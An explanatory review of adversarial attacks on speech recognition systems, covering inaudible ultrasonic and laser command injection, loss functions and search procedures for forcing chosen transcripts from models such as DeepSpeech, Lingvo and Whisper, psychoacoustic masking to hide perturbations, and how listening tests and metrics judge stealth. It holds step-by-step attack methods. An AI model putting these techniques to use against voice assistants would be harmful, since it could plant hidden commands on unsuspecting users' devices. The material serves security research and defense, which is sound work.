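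Ultrasound removes one of the main constraints on adversarial examples. A perturbation played as audible sound has to be quiet or well disguised, but people cannot hear an ultrasonic one, however strong it becomes inside the microphone. But the microphone distorts the perturbation. If δ is the intended perturbation, the microphone adds roughly B·δ + (B/2)·δ² to the user's voice, where B varies between devices. If the attacker ignores the second term, the recognizer receives a different signal from the one the perturbation was computed for. Ling and colleagues therefore simulate the ultrasonic channel while computing the perturbation, which they regard as tolerating the distortion rather than cancelling it.

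### Blocking the signal or detecting its traces

The most direct defense is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this and gave the iPhone 6 Plus as an example, because it resisted almost all their commands. Xia and colleagues later found that it resisted them because its amplifier has a low gain, which kept its output proportional to the input up to 115 dB, while that of an iPhone X began to deviate at 73 dB. The low gain also makes the phone worse at recognizing quiet speech. In their test with a soft spoken command played from 20 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus never recognized the command, while the iPhone X always did.

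A filter in front of the amplifier could block ultrasound without weakening speech. But to stop near-ultrasound too, it would have to start at 16 kHz, which is within the range that microphones are meant to record. Alternatively, a device could listen for ultrasound with a second microphone and ignore any command accompanied by ultrasound. Both defenses require new hardware, so they would not protect existing devices.

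Software can look for traces of the distortion instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate injected from ordinary recordings of "Hey Siri", and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly, seven of each kind. This is very little evidence, since a detector that catches only two attacks in three would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. The recordings were also all of the same phrase, in voices from two speech synthesizers.

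Roy and colleagues built a more careful detector that looks for traces of the m² term. Human speech has almost no energy below 50 Hz, but m² has some. Because fans and wind also produce low frequencies, the detector checks whether the low-frequency energy rises and falls with the loudness of the speech, as it does for m². It also checks whether the waveform is skewed towards positive values, because m² is never negative.

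In a test on five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks, the detector caught 98% of the attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be lower in a home, where almost every command is genuine and even rare false alarms would outnumber real attacks.

Roy and colleagues, unlike Zhang and colleagues, also tried to defeat their own detector. An attacker could add a sound equal to −m² to cancel the trace, but it would have to match the ultrasound exactly at the microphone, and low and high frequencies travel through a room differently. Adding noise hides the connection with the voice but raises the energy below 50 Hz, which is itself suspicious. About 4,000 altered attack signals, most with random noise, did not reduce the detector's accuracy much. They acknowledge having no proof that a better attack is impossible.

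Xia and colleagues say that specially made signals, including their own, can evade the earlier detectors that rely on a single microphone. Their alternative relies on near-ultrasound partly surviving the filter. It squares the part of the recording above 16 kHz and compares the result with the speech below that frequency. If they match, the speech came from the near-ultrasound. The method made no errors on 200 attacks and 100 genuine commands, but those were simulations based on recordings from one model of phone, and none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection. It also can't work against a carrier at 30 kHz, because the recording no longer contains it.

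Other defenses check where a command comes from. Roy and colleagues considered comparing loudness at several microphones, since ultrasound fades faster than speech, but two beams from opposite directions could fool this test. In *Using Sonar for Liveness Detection to Protect Smart Speakers Against Remote Attackers* (2020), Lee, Zhao and colleagues built a speaker that tracks the user with inaudible sound and checks that the voice comes from the same direction. It rejected remote attacks with an average accuracy of 95.5% at 2 metres. An attacker directly behind the user would presumably be harder to reject.

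To defend against attacks through a table, one of the researchers behind *SurfingAttack* suggested putting the phone on a tablecloth, according to SciTechDaily. Soft woven fabric transmits the vibrations poorly. *SUAD* (2025) proposes an active defense that plays an ultrasonic signal in a loop. When an attack arrives, its carrier combines with this signal in the microphone and produces noise that spoils the command. Because the defender does not know when an attack will start or which carrier it will use, the training varies both. The defense aims to spoil more than 70% of commands, so an attacker who kept trying would still sometimes succeed.

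A laser attack leaves none of the ultrasonic traces. A device with several microphones could ignore a command that only one of them receives, since a voice reaches them all and a narrow beam may not. Manufacturers could also cover the microphone's opening or block the direct path to it, but a 2019 blog post on *Light Commands* notes that an attacker can use a stronger laser to compensate for the cover or burn through it.

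## Computing a perturbation that yields a chosen transcript

An adversarial perturbation causes the recognizer to transcribe audio incorrectly, whereas ultrasound and laser attacks deliver a real command that it transcribes correctly. The first adversarial attacks on neural recognizers assumed white-box access and fed the altered file directly to the model. The attacker chooses a loss and uses gradient descent to change the waveform until that loss is low. Early attempts caused many errors but could not make the recognizer output a sentence the attacker had chosen.

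### Houdini: a loss built from the error rate

The word error rate (WER) would be the obvious thing to attack, but it gives the search no direction. A tiny change to the waveform usually leaves every word as it was, so the WER does not move at all until a word suddenly flips. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, worked around this with a loss that multiplies the WER by a smooth factor:

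loss = P[γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)] · WER(ŷ, y)

Here y is the correct text, ŷ is the text the model currently outputs, g is the model's score for a text, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor is 0.5 if the two texts have equal scores and about 0.98 if the wrong text scores 2 higher. This factor changes smoothly with the waveform, so it has a gradient. It never exceeds 1 and approaches 1 as the model becomes more confident in the wrong text, so the loss approaches the true error rate without exceeding it.

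Cisse and colleagues attacked a recognizer similar to Deep Speech 2. It had a word error rate (WER) of 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Their smallest perturbations raised the WER to 46.5%, compared with 20% for perturbations of the same size computed with the loss normally used to train such models. At the largest size they tried, the figures were 96.1% and 68%. In a listening test at the smallest size, people correctly matched a clip to the original or the altered version 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

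Targeted attacks were less successful. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", Cisse and colleagues chose the similar-sounding target "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which sounds close to the target but has three errors against its five words. When the target sounded very different from the original, the model transcribed the recording incorrectly, but the result did not much resemble the target either. They concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on images.

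### The CTC loss

Carlini and Wagner soon showed that any sentence could be a target, and they did it with the very training loss that Houdini had outperformed. In DeepSpeech, the model they attacked, many strings of symbols reduce to the same text. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss for a target t is the negative logarithm of their total probability:

L(x, t) = −log Σ p₁(π₁) · p₂(π₂) · … · p_N(π_N), summed over all strings π that reduce to t

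Each string π has one symbol per frame, and p_i(π_i) is the probability of its symbol in frame i. The string is called an alignment because it specifies which frames produce which letters.

With three frames, five alignments reduce to the target "ab": aab, abb, a-b, ab- and -ab, where the hyphen is the blank symbol (papers usually write ε). Suppose the network transcribes the original recording as "b" with fairly high confidence. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the blank in the first and third frames and to "b" in the second, and 0.1 to every other symbol. The attacker then finds a perturbation that changes only the first frame's probabilities, to 0.6 for "a", 0.1 for "b" and 0.3 for the blank.

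| Alignment | Original recording | Altered recording |
|---|---|---|
| aab | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| abb | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| a-b | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| ab- | 0.064 | 0.384 |
| -ab | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Total probability of "ab" | 0.082 | 0.447 |
| CTC loss | 2.50 | 0.81 |

The altered recording now yields "ab", because the most likely symbols are "a", "b" and the blank. However, the loss is still well above zero, so a search that minimizes it will keep changing the recording even though the transcript is already right. The second stage of the attack avoids these unnecessary changes.

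Listing alignments by hand works only for tiny examples. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives a formula for how many there are. For T frames and U characters with no double letters, it is the number of ways to choose T − U items from T + U. That is 5 for the example above, but around 10⁴⁰ for 50 characters in 100 frames, which is two seconds of audio in DeepSpeech. Dynamic programming avoids the list by merging alignments that have reached the same point. After two frames of the original recording, "aa" (0.01) and "-a" (0.08) have both produced an "a" and can continue in the same ways, so the algorithm carries forward their sum, 0.09. Every step is a sum or a product, so the result has a gradient.

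### Searching for the quietest perturbation

Ideally, the attacker would solve this problem directly:

minimize the peak level of δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t

C is the whole path from waveform to text. Gradient descent handles the condition badly, for the same reason that it can't work with the WER. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with the CTC loss. They also replaced the peak level in the quantity to minimize, because a search that pushes down the loudest sample tends to oscillate without settling. The sum of the squared samples, ‖δ‖², behaves better, and the peak became a separate limit τ:

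minimize ‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ, t), subject to peak level of δ relative to x ≤ τ

A larger c puts more weight on reaching the target and less on keeping the perturbation small. The limit shrinks as the search goes on:

1. Start with a generous τ and search until the model outputs exactly t.
2. Save this δ, lower τ, and continue the search from there.
3. Stop when the search finds no solution under the new limit, and keep the last δ that worked.

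Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient back through the feature extraction to the individual samples, as in the hidden-command attack of 2016. That attack built its sound one frame at a time, but Carlini and Wagner adjusted the entire recording at once. A sample shared by two overlapping frames can then be adjusted to suit both, and because DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, a change early in the recording can help produce a later letter.

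Carlini and Wagner used 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech. For each, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random from those short enough to fit the recording's frames. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, and the perturbations had a mean peak level of −31 dB relative to the speech. Some perturbations were not quiet, since the 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, or about 18% to 0.6% of the speech's peak.

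Each extra character in the target raised the required perturbation by about 0.1 dB, so a target 20 characters longer needed a perturbation about a quarter larger in amplitude. Longer recordings were easier to attack, and the two effects seemed to roughly cancel, although the data were not sufficient to confirm this.

Producing a chosen transcript requires many small steps. On images, an attacker can often succeed with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction the gradient indicates. Carlini and Wagner found that on audio, a single step could cause a wrong transcript but not a chosen one. The CTC loss at first falls quickly in that direction, faster than it does toward a known adversarial example, but then levels off at a value far too high to produce the chosen transcript. They attribute this to the feature extraction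 and the recurrent layers, which make the output a strongly nonlinear function of the waveform.

This may also explain part of Houdini's failure with distant targets. Houdini already took repeated steps, and its loss was probably not the obstacle, since Carlini and Wagner succeeded with a loss that did worse in the Houdini paper's comparison. A longer search with a gradually tightening limit on the perturbation seems to have mattered more.

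### A second stage with a fixed alignment

Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the CTC loss also rewards making the model more confident in the "A". This makes the perturbation louder without helping the attacker.

The second stage uses a loss that ignores letters that have already won. It needs to know which symbol should win in each frame, so it takes the alignment π from the first stage by reading off the most likely symbol in every frame of the successful example. Trying all alignments would take far too long. With z_i(s) for the network's score for symbol s in frame i, the margin loss for that frame is

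ℓ_i = max( highest z_i(s) among the other symbols − z_i(π_i), 0 )

The margin loss is positive while another symbol scores higher than the target symbol, and it reaches zero once the target symbol scores highest. The published formula swaps the two scores, which would make the loss zero when the target symbol scores lower. In the "ab" example, the target symbol of the alignment ab- already scores highest in all three frames, so the margin loss is zero and the search only needs to make δ quieter.

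Some characters are also harder to produce than others. A single weight c has to be large enough for the hardest one, which makes it too large for the rest. Carlini and Wagner gave each position its own weight:

minimize ‖δ‖² + Σ c_i · ℓ_i, subject to the same limit τ

Optimizing with the margin loss, starting from the first-stage perturbation, lowered the mean level from −31 to −38 dB, or about 1.3% of the speech's peak. However, success is only certain with greedy decoding. The margin loss stops increasing the target symbols' lead once they are even slightly ahead, so beam search can still produce a different text. An attacker who does not know the decoder would be better off with the louder first-stage version.

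### Dense text, music and silence

Speech at 150 words a minute contains about 15 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner reached DeepSpeech's maximum of 50 characters per second, with a mean perturbation level of −18 dB. At this density there is no room for blanks, so the transcript cannot contain double letters. Only one alignment is possible, so the attacker can use the margin loss from the start.

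The original recording does not have to contain speech. With five-second clips of classical music, the attack needed 20,000 iterations, compared with at most 5,000 for the ordinary attack. The perturbation averaged −20 dB, a tenth of the music's peak amplitude. Starting from music is probably harder than starting from a spoken sentence because music contains no speech sounds for the attacker to reuse.

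Silence was the easiest target for Carlini and Wagner, who could turn any phrase into an empty transcript with perturbations below −45 dB. They counted a transcript as silent if it contained only blanks and spaces, and used a margin loss that reaches zero in each frame once a blank or space scores higher than every letter. The ease of silencing speech partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, because the attacker can suppress unneeded sounds and keep a subset that nearly matches the target, whereas in a short recording they must create new sounds. It also suggests that keeping a conversation out of a transcript is considerably easier than replacing it with chosen words.

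### The loss for encoder-decoder models

Encoder-decoder models such as Lingvo and Whisper produce one token at a time, so they have no frame-by-frame alignment to sum over. The usual attack loss is the cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithms of the target tokens' probabilities:

L(x, t) = −Σ log p(t_i | t₁, …, t_{i−1}, x)

The earlier tokens in this formula come from the target, even if the model would currently output something else. This technique, called teacher forcing, lets the attacker compute the gradient for all positions in one pass. Qin and colleagues used this loss against Lingvo, with the same shrinking limit, as the first stage of an attack that then hides the perturbation from listeners.

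Teacher forcing can make an attack look closer to success than it is. Suppose a target has ten tokens. In one attempt, nine have a probability of 0.99 and the first has 0.3, while a competing token has 0.7. The loss is 1.29. In another attempt, all ten have a probability of 0.8, and the loss is 2.23. Greedy decoding produces the target in the second attempt despite the higher loss. In the first attempt, it picks the competing token at the start, and every later prediction then depends on that wrong token, although the loss was computed with the correct one in its place. The attacker therefore has to check the real output during the search instead of relying on the loss.

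These losses have changed little since. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) uses teacher-forced cross-entropy for untargeted attacks on Whisper and CTC loss for the same kind of attack on wav2vec 2.0, a newer model that learns from raw waveforms. *TransferBreaker* (2026) compares attacks using the same two losses.

The attack also works on newer designs. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, tested it on twelve models, which covered four designs (a CTC model, a recurrent encoder-decoder, a Transformer and Whisper), each trained at three levels of numerical precision. For each model, they used 100 LibriSpeech recordings with a different random target for each, and ran the attack for 4,000 iterations per recording. Ten models produced all 100 targets exactly, and the other two produced 99 and 92. A success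 rate close to 100% was therefore not specific to DeepSpeech, although attacks on Whisper raise further problems.

### Audibility, playback and other models

The 2018 result applies when the attacker knows the model completely and the file reaches it unchanged. Listeners can also hear many of the perturbations. Qin et al. and Schönherr et al. addressed this by using a model of human hearing to decide where to put them.

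The examples also break easily. Random noise too faint to affect the transcription of ordinary speech destroyed the chosen transcript. Carlini and Wagner could make an example survive such noise by including the noise in the search, but the perturbation then had to be about 10 dB louder, or three times the amplitude. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. MP3 encoding has no useful gradient, so they encoded the audio at each step but computed the gradient as if the encoding had changed nothing. Individual steps are then slightly wrong, but on average they go in the right direction. None of the examples survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

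Even a change in how the computer rounds numbers can make an adversarial example fail. Pizarro and colleagues computed 100 examples for a CTC model using 32-bit numbers, then ran the same model in a less precise 16-bit format. All 100 worked at 32 bits, but only 17 gave the exact target at 16 bits. On ordinary speech, the same change raised the WER only from 2.04% to 2.05%. Most of the failures were near misses, with a WER of 26% against the target, so counting only exact matches overstates the damage. Still, a search that shrinks the perturbation until it barely works probably leaves little margin for such differences, and an attacker usually can't know which number format a commercial service uses.

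Carlini and Wagner left open whether their examples would work on models other than DeepSpeech. In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021) tested examples of this type on four other recognizers. The word error rate, measured against the original words, rose from 16% to 28% on wav2letter, from 32% to 49% on Kaldi, from 35% to 85% on CMU Sphinx, and from 7% to 10% for human listeners.

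That shows that the perturbations disturb other systems, but not that they make those systems output the chosen sentence, because the study compared the output only with the original text. DeepSpeech's own WER was just 49%, whereas a recognizer that outputs an unrelated sentence should get nearly every word wrong, so some of these examples may not have worked even on DeepSpeech.

### The cost of an example

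In 2018, computing one adversarial example took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card, or a few minutes per example when the card processed ten at once. That is fast enough for someone preparing a single recording but too slow for attacking live speech. Generating the thousands of examples that a defender might want for training would also take a lot of computing time.

Much of the time goes into finding the quietest perturbation that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this search. The attacker sets a limit on the size of δ in advance, takes steps along the gradient, and scales δ back whenever it exceeds the limit. *TransferBreaker*, for example, compares attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 27 dB for every recording. Using the same SNR makes attacks easy to compare, but it shows only whether an attack works at that SNR, not how quiet the perturbation could have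 been.

Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025), in *Decoding Deception*, report that targeted PGD takes 5 to 10 minutes per example, against about 25 minutes for an attack of the Carlini–Wagner type on the medium-sized Whisper model. They give no success rate for the targeted version, only five sample transcripts from a compressed version of Whisper's large model:

| Original words | Output after the attack | SNR |
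|---|---|---|
| "Okay google, call 911." | "okay google, call 999." | 31 dB |
| "Hey alexa." | "Hey roger." | 30 dB |
| "Okay Google, open Youtube." | "Okay Google, uninstall Youtube." | 22 dB |
| "Stuff it into you his belly counselled him." | "Google mark. My calender." | 18 dB |
| "A cold, lucid indifference reigned in his soul." | "Google cancel my schedule." | 15 dB |

Only one word changes in the first three cases. The two that replace the whole sentence have the loudest perturbations. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit Houdini's difficulty with distant targets. They also suggest that an attacker should look for a recording that already resembles the command.

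Untargeted attacks are much faster. Aravindhan G and colleagues used the single-step method to make examples in under ten seconds, compared with about two minutes for an earlier attack. But the faster method needs a louder perturbation, especially against a strong model. At an SNR of about 19 dB, the WER of the smallest Whisper model rose from 5.6% to 26.7%, while that of the compressed large model rose only from 2.1% to 6.4%. Raising the large model's WER to 38% required an SNR of about 11 dB. For the Whisper models, the method altered the spectrogram rather than the waveform, so an attacker would still need to find a sound that produces those features.

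*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a similar time, about ten seconds for 50 steps, for its surrogate-based attack, which also aims only to cause errors. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) describes the fastest method, which takes 0.0067 seconds per example, less than a thousandth of that time. The method alters the compressed representation inside a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound, and is up to 1,980 times faster than a Carlini–Wagner attack on the same task. However, the task was to make a classifier pick the wrong label from a fixed list of spoken commands, which is far simpler than producing a whole sentence.

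Computation takes even longer when the example has to survive playback, because the search must account for the distortions along the way. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), 10,000 iterations with all the simulated distortions took just over two days on one graphics processor, or more than 17 seconds per iteration. The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech ran up to 5,000 iterations in about an hour.

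## Keeping the perturbation below the threshold of hearing

A limit on the loudest sample is the same for every frequency and moment, but people hear faint sounds more easily at some frequencies and moments than at others. For example, a faint hiss can be inaudible during a vowel but noticeable in the pause after it. An attacker therefore needs to know how strong a perturbation can be at each frequency and moment before people hear it. MP3 compression calculates these thresholds to discard sounds that listeners would not miss. Schönherr and colleagues used the same calculation to decide where to add the perturbation.

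### How one sound hides another

In a silent room, the faintest tone a person can hear depends on its frequency. A common approximation of this threshold in quiet, in decibels and with F as the frequency in kilohertz, is

3.64 F^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(F − 3.3)²) + 0.001 F⁴

The threshold of hearing in quiet is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3.4 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, close to where hearing is most sensitive.

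In frequency masking, a louder sound, called the masker, raises the threshold of hearing at nearby frequencies. If a 60 dB tone is playing at 1,000 Hz, most people will not hear a 20 dB tone at 1,250 Hz, although they would easily hear it in silence.

The ear separates frequencies only coarsely, and two tones interfere when they fall within the same critical band. The Bark scale divides the range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz into 24 such bands:

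b(f) = 13 arctan(0.00076 f) + 3.5 arctan((f/7500)²)

A step of 250 Hz covers about 1.5 Bark when it starts at 1,000 Hz, but only 0.3 Bark when it starts at 5,000 Hz.

A loud sound also hides quieter ones shortly after it and, more briefly, before it. Attacks often leave out this temporal masking, as does *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which perturbs speech to protect it from voice cloning.

### The threshold for one frame

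Qin and colleagues compute the masking threshold in four steps:

1. Take a frame of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and compute the power of each frequency bin in decibels. The bins are 7.8 Hz apart. Shift all the levels so that the strongest is 96 dB.
2. Choose the maskers. A masker has to be a local peak, lie above the threshold in quiet and be the strongest bin within half a Bark. Its level L includes the power of the two neighbouring bins.
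3. Compute how much each masker contributes at other frequencies. For a masker at b Bark and a bin d Bark away, the contribution is T = L − 6.025 − 0.275b − slope · d. This is the spreading function. The slope is 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher ones it is 27 − 0.37(L − 40) for maskers above 40 dB, so loud sounds mask further upwards.
4. Convert the contributions and the threshold in quiet from decibels to powers, add them up, and convert the sum back. The result is the global threshold θ.

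Suppose the only masker is the 1,000 Hz tone, and its level after the shift in step 1 is 60 dB. The tone lies at 8.5 Bark, so the fixed part of the formula subtracts 8.4 dB. The table shows the threshold calculation for one bin on each side of the tone.

| | Bin at 750 Hz | Bin at 1,250 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the masker | 1.74 Bark | 1.46 Bark |
| Slope | 27 dB per Bark | 19.6 dB per Bark |
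| Masker's contribution | 60 − 8.4 − 47.0 = 4.6 dB | 60 − 8.4 − 28.7 = 22.9 dB |
| Threshold in quiet | 4.5 dB | 2.5 dB |
| Global threshold | 7.6 dB | 23 dB |

A perturbation of 15 dB would be inaudible at 1,250 Hz but audible at 750 Hz. A second masker that also contributed 23 dB at 1,250 Hz would raise the threshold there to 26 dB.

Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone. Noise-like sounds mask more strongly, so this makes the estimated threshold conservative. The fixed 96 dB level is a less safe assumption, because the attacker doesn't control the volume. If a listener turns it up by 20 dB, a perturbation that was inaudible only because it fell below the threshold in quiet can become audible.

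### Hiding commands from Kaldi's users

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi with full access to the model and fed it the altered files directly. They took the thresholds H from MP3 compression and, at each step of the search, computed how far the perturbation's level D was below them:

Φ = H − D + λ

The tolerance λ lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels. The attack sets negative values of Φ to zero, rescales the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by the result. If the threshold H is 40 dB and the perturbation level D is 45 dB, the gradient at that point becomes zero with λ = 0, and the search stops adding sound there. With λ = 20, the perturbation can still grow by 15 dB. A second factor, which depends only on H, steers the changes towards points where the threshold is high.

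The attacker also has to choose when each part of the command should occur. Many sequences of states lead to the target text, because Kaldi's Markov model accepts the same sentence at many speeds. Forced alignment, a standard Kaldi procedure, finds the sequence that best fits the original recording. If none fits, the attacker divides the recording equally among the states. With λ = 20, forced alignment lowered the word error rate (WER) against the target from 64% to 36% and the perturbation's average excess over the thresholds from 7.0 to 5.5 dB.

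The tolerance has a large effect on both figures. These are the results for speech after 500 iterations with forced alignment:

| Tolerance λ | WER against the target | Average excess over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

Even with a tolerance of zero, the perturbation exceeded the thresholds somewhat, partly because changing one frequency bin also affects neighbouring bins. Music hid the perturbation better, and the average excess at zero tolerance was 2.0 dB.

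The often-quoted success rate of 98% comes from another test, in which the search could run for up to 5,000 iterations. Schönherr and colleagues paired random recordings with random commands, excluding commands that were too long for the recording, and counted only exact transcripts. Between two and nine of the 100 attempts in each setting failed. The 98% rate was for speech with a tolerance of 40 dB, so it doesn't apply to perturbations that stay strictly below the thresholds.

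They then ran two listening tests with headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody detected the hidden command. When they heard the perturbation alone, they recognized no speech in it.

In the second test, 30 people rated the quality of altered speech, music and birdsong recordings from 0 to 100 against the original. The analysis left out three who failed the built-in checks. The set also included an unmarked copy of the original and a version made without hearing thresholds. Using the thresholds clearly improved the ratings, but the original usually scored higher. The exception was one of the three birdsong recordings, for which listeners often rated the altered versions about as highly as the original. Listeners could therefore usually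 tell that the audio had been changed, even though the attack hid the command completely.

### A penalty for audible sound

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo and made the threshold part of the loss. Let p(k) be the perturbation's level in bin k, shifted by the same amount as the recording's. With 1,025 bins per frame, the masking loss is

ℓ_mask = (1/1025) · Σ max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

This is a hinge loss, which is zero up to a limit and then rises steadily. In the bin at 1,250 Hz, a perturbation of 30 dB adds 7 to the sum, and one of 20 dB adds nothing. Making an already masked sound quieter does not reduce the loss, so the perturbation can be as loud as the threshold allows.

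The logarithm in these levels made the gradients unstable, so in practice Qin and colleagues compared powers instead of decibels. As a result, exceeding a 53 dB threshold by 7 dB counts 1,000 times as much as exceeding a 23 dB threshold by the same amount.

Minimizing the masking loss from the start did not work well, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the threshold while it also has to fool the network. The attack therefore has two stages:

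1. Ignore masking and find a small perturbation that produces the target, with a shrinking limit on the largest sample.
2. Remove that limit and minimize ℓ_net + α · ℓ_mask, where ℓ_net is the cross-entropy for the target text. Raise α when the attack still works at a regular check, and lower it when the attack fails.

Qin and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, each with a different sentence of similar length as its target. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as their exact targets, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error.

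The listening study recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed control questions. Each person did one of three experiments, wore headphones, and could replay the clips.

| Question | Clean audio | Masked perturbation | Carlini–Wagner perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Is this clip identical to the clean one? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |
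| Which sounds more natural, this clip or the clean one? (the clean one) | – | 66% | 82% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so people who heard a single clip could not reliably tell that anyone had altered it. In a direct comparison, they still preferred the clean audio 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is therefore accurate only for listeners who don't have the original. Listeners usually don't have it in an attack, unless the attacker alters a well-known song.

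### The question put to listeners

The other clips in a test can also affect listeners' answers. Qin and colleagues repeated their study with louder examples designed to work in simulated rooms, and the share of people who heard noise in the clean clips fell from 19% to 6%. They think the obviously noisy examples made the clean clips easier to recognize.

Many studies test only whether people still understand the words. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners recognized 93.5% of the original spoken commands and 92% of the altered ones. The paper calls the attack stealthy, but 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy, which is too many for an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion.

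*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes a survey that gave listeners more help each time they heard a clip. They first said whether they noticed anything abnormal. They were then told that the clip contained a voice and wrote down any words they heard. Finally, they picked the hidden phrase from eight options. For five of the six clips, only one or two of 25 people chose correctly, compared with about three expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that listeners could not make out the phrase, but only the first question tests whether the sound arouses suspicion.

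The way a listening test presents its clips can also reveal the answer. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers listened through an online player that displayed a small picture of each waveform. A visible difference between two pictures could have helped them answer.

### Do the usual measures predict what people hear?

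Listening tests are slow, so most papers report a computed measure. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and maximum amplitude are the simplest, but they ignore masking. With a tolerance of 20 dB, Schönherr and colleagues measured an SNR of 21.8 dB; with a tolerance of zero, they measured 19.4 dB. By SNR, the stricter setting was noisier, even though its perturbations exceeded the hearing thresholds by less.

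*Perception-Aware Attack* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case in which the perturbation is an exact copy of the music. Adding it only makes the music louder, which listeners barely mind, yet the SNR is 0 dB, the same as for equally strong noise.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested the common rule that a perturbation is acceptable if its peak is at least 32 dB below the speech's peak. They applied universal perturbations to one-second spoken commands. For nearly every command, about 90% or more of the altered recordings satisfied the rule. Eighteen people then heard a clean clip and an altered one, then a repeat of one of them, and had to say which clip had been repeated.

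Participants were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones. The last figure is close to what guessing would produce, but each is based on only 36 answers. Participants easily understood the altered commands, so a comprehension test would not have revealed the problem.

The 32 dB rule fails because it measures only peaks. Part of a one-second clip is silent, and no speech masks the perturbation there. When Vadillo and Santana compared average levels outside the speech, the perturbation did not meet the rule in most clips and was less than 20 dB below the background in about half. They recommend measuring the spoken part and the background separately. Universal perturbations have to be stronger than those computed for a single recording, so these detection rates are probably too high for single-recording perturbations.

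Two standard speech measures more closely reflect what people hear. Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 and estimates how good a recording sounds compared with the original. Short-Time Objective Intelligibility (STOI) runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well people would understand it. For perturbations at an SNR of 27 dB, *TransferBreaker* reports a STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0. The STOI is almost perfect but the PESQ is only fair to good, because a steady hiss hardly affects the words but may be faintly audible in the pauses. A high STOI therefore shows that speech is still usable, but is little evidence that the attack is hidden.

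Learned metrics are trained on listeners' judgments. *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (2020) presents one based on the smallest changes that people could hear in online tests. A study with 30 listeners in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such metrics work best on the kinds of change they were trained on. The researchers altered speech in three ways and correlated several measures with the listeners' similarity ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that a measure ranks the clips exactly as people do, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation should be negative for maximum amplitude, since a larger perturbation sounds less like the original.

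| Measure | Added noise | Environmental sounds | Changed pitch or tempo | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Maximum amplitude | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
| NISQA (a learned quality metric) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Regression on listeners' ratings | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Maximum amplitude is a good guide when all the perturbations are plain noise, but not for comparing different kinds of attack. The regression did best overall, but Duan and colleagues trained it on their own speech samples, so it may do worse on new kinds of sound. They also asked how similar the speakers sounded, because their attack targeted speaker recognition. A recording with birdsong in the background could score well on that question even if everyone heard the birds.

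The largest of these studies, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025), had 200 volunteers judge 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. SNR had a correlation of only 0.18 with ratings on a five-point scale. The correlation rose to 0.26 when people instead chose which of two altered versions was closer to the original, a task that avoids differences in how people use a scale. On the same task, CDPAM, a learned metric for speech, had a correlation of 0.22, and the best existing measure reached 0.44.

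Their own model reached 0.65 on held-out clips with the same six types of alteration used in training. These alterations were generic, such as random noise and speed changes, and were not computed against a model, so real attacks might give different results. According to an article by the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo considers a general measure an open problem, since different types of audio will probably need different metrics.

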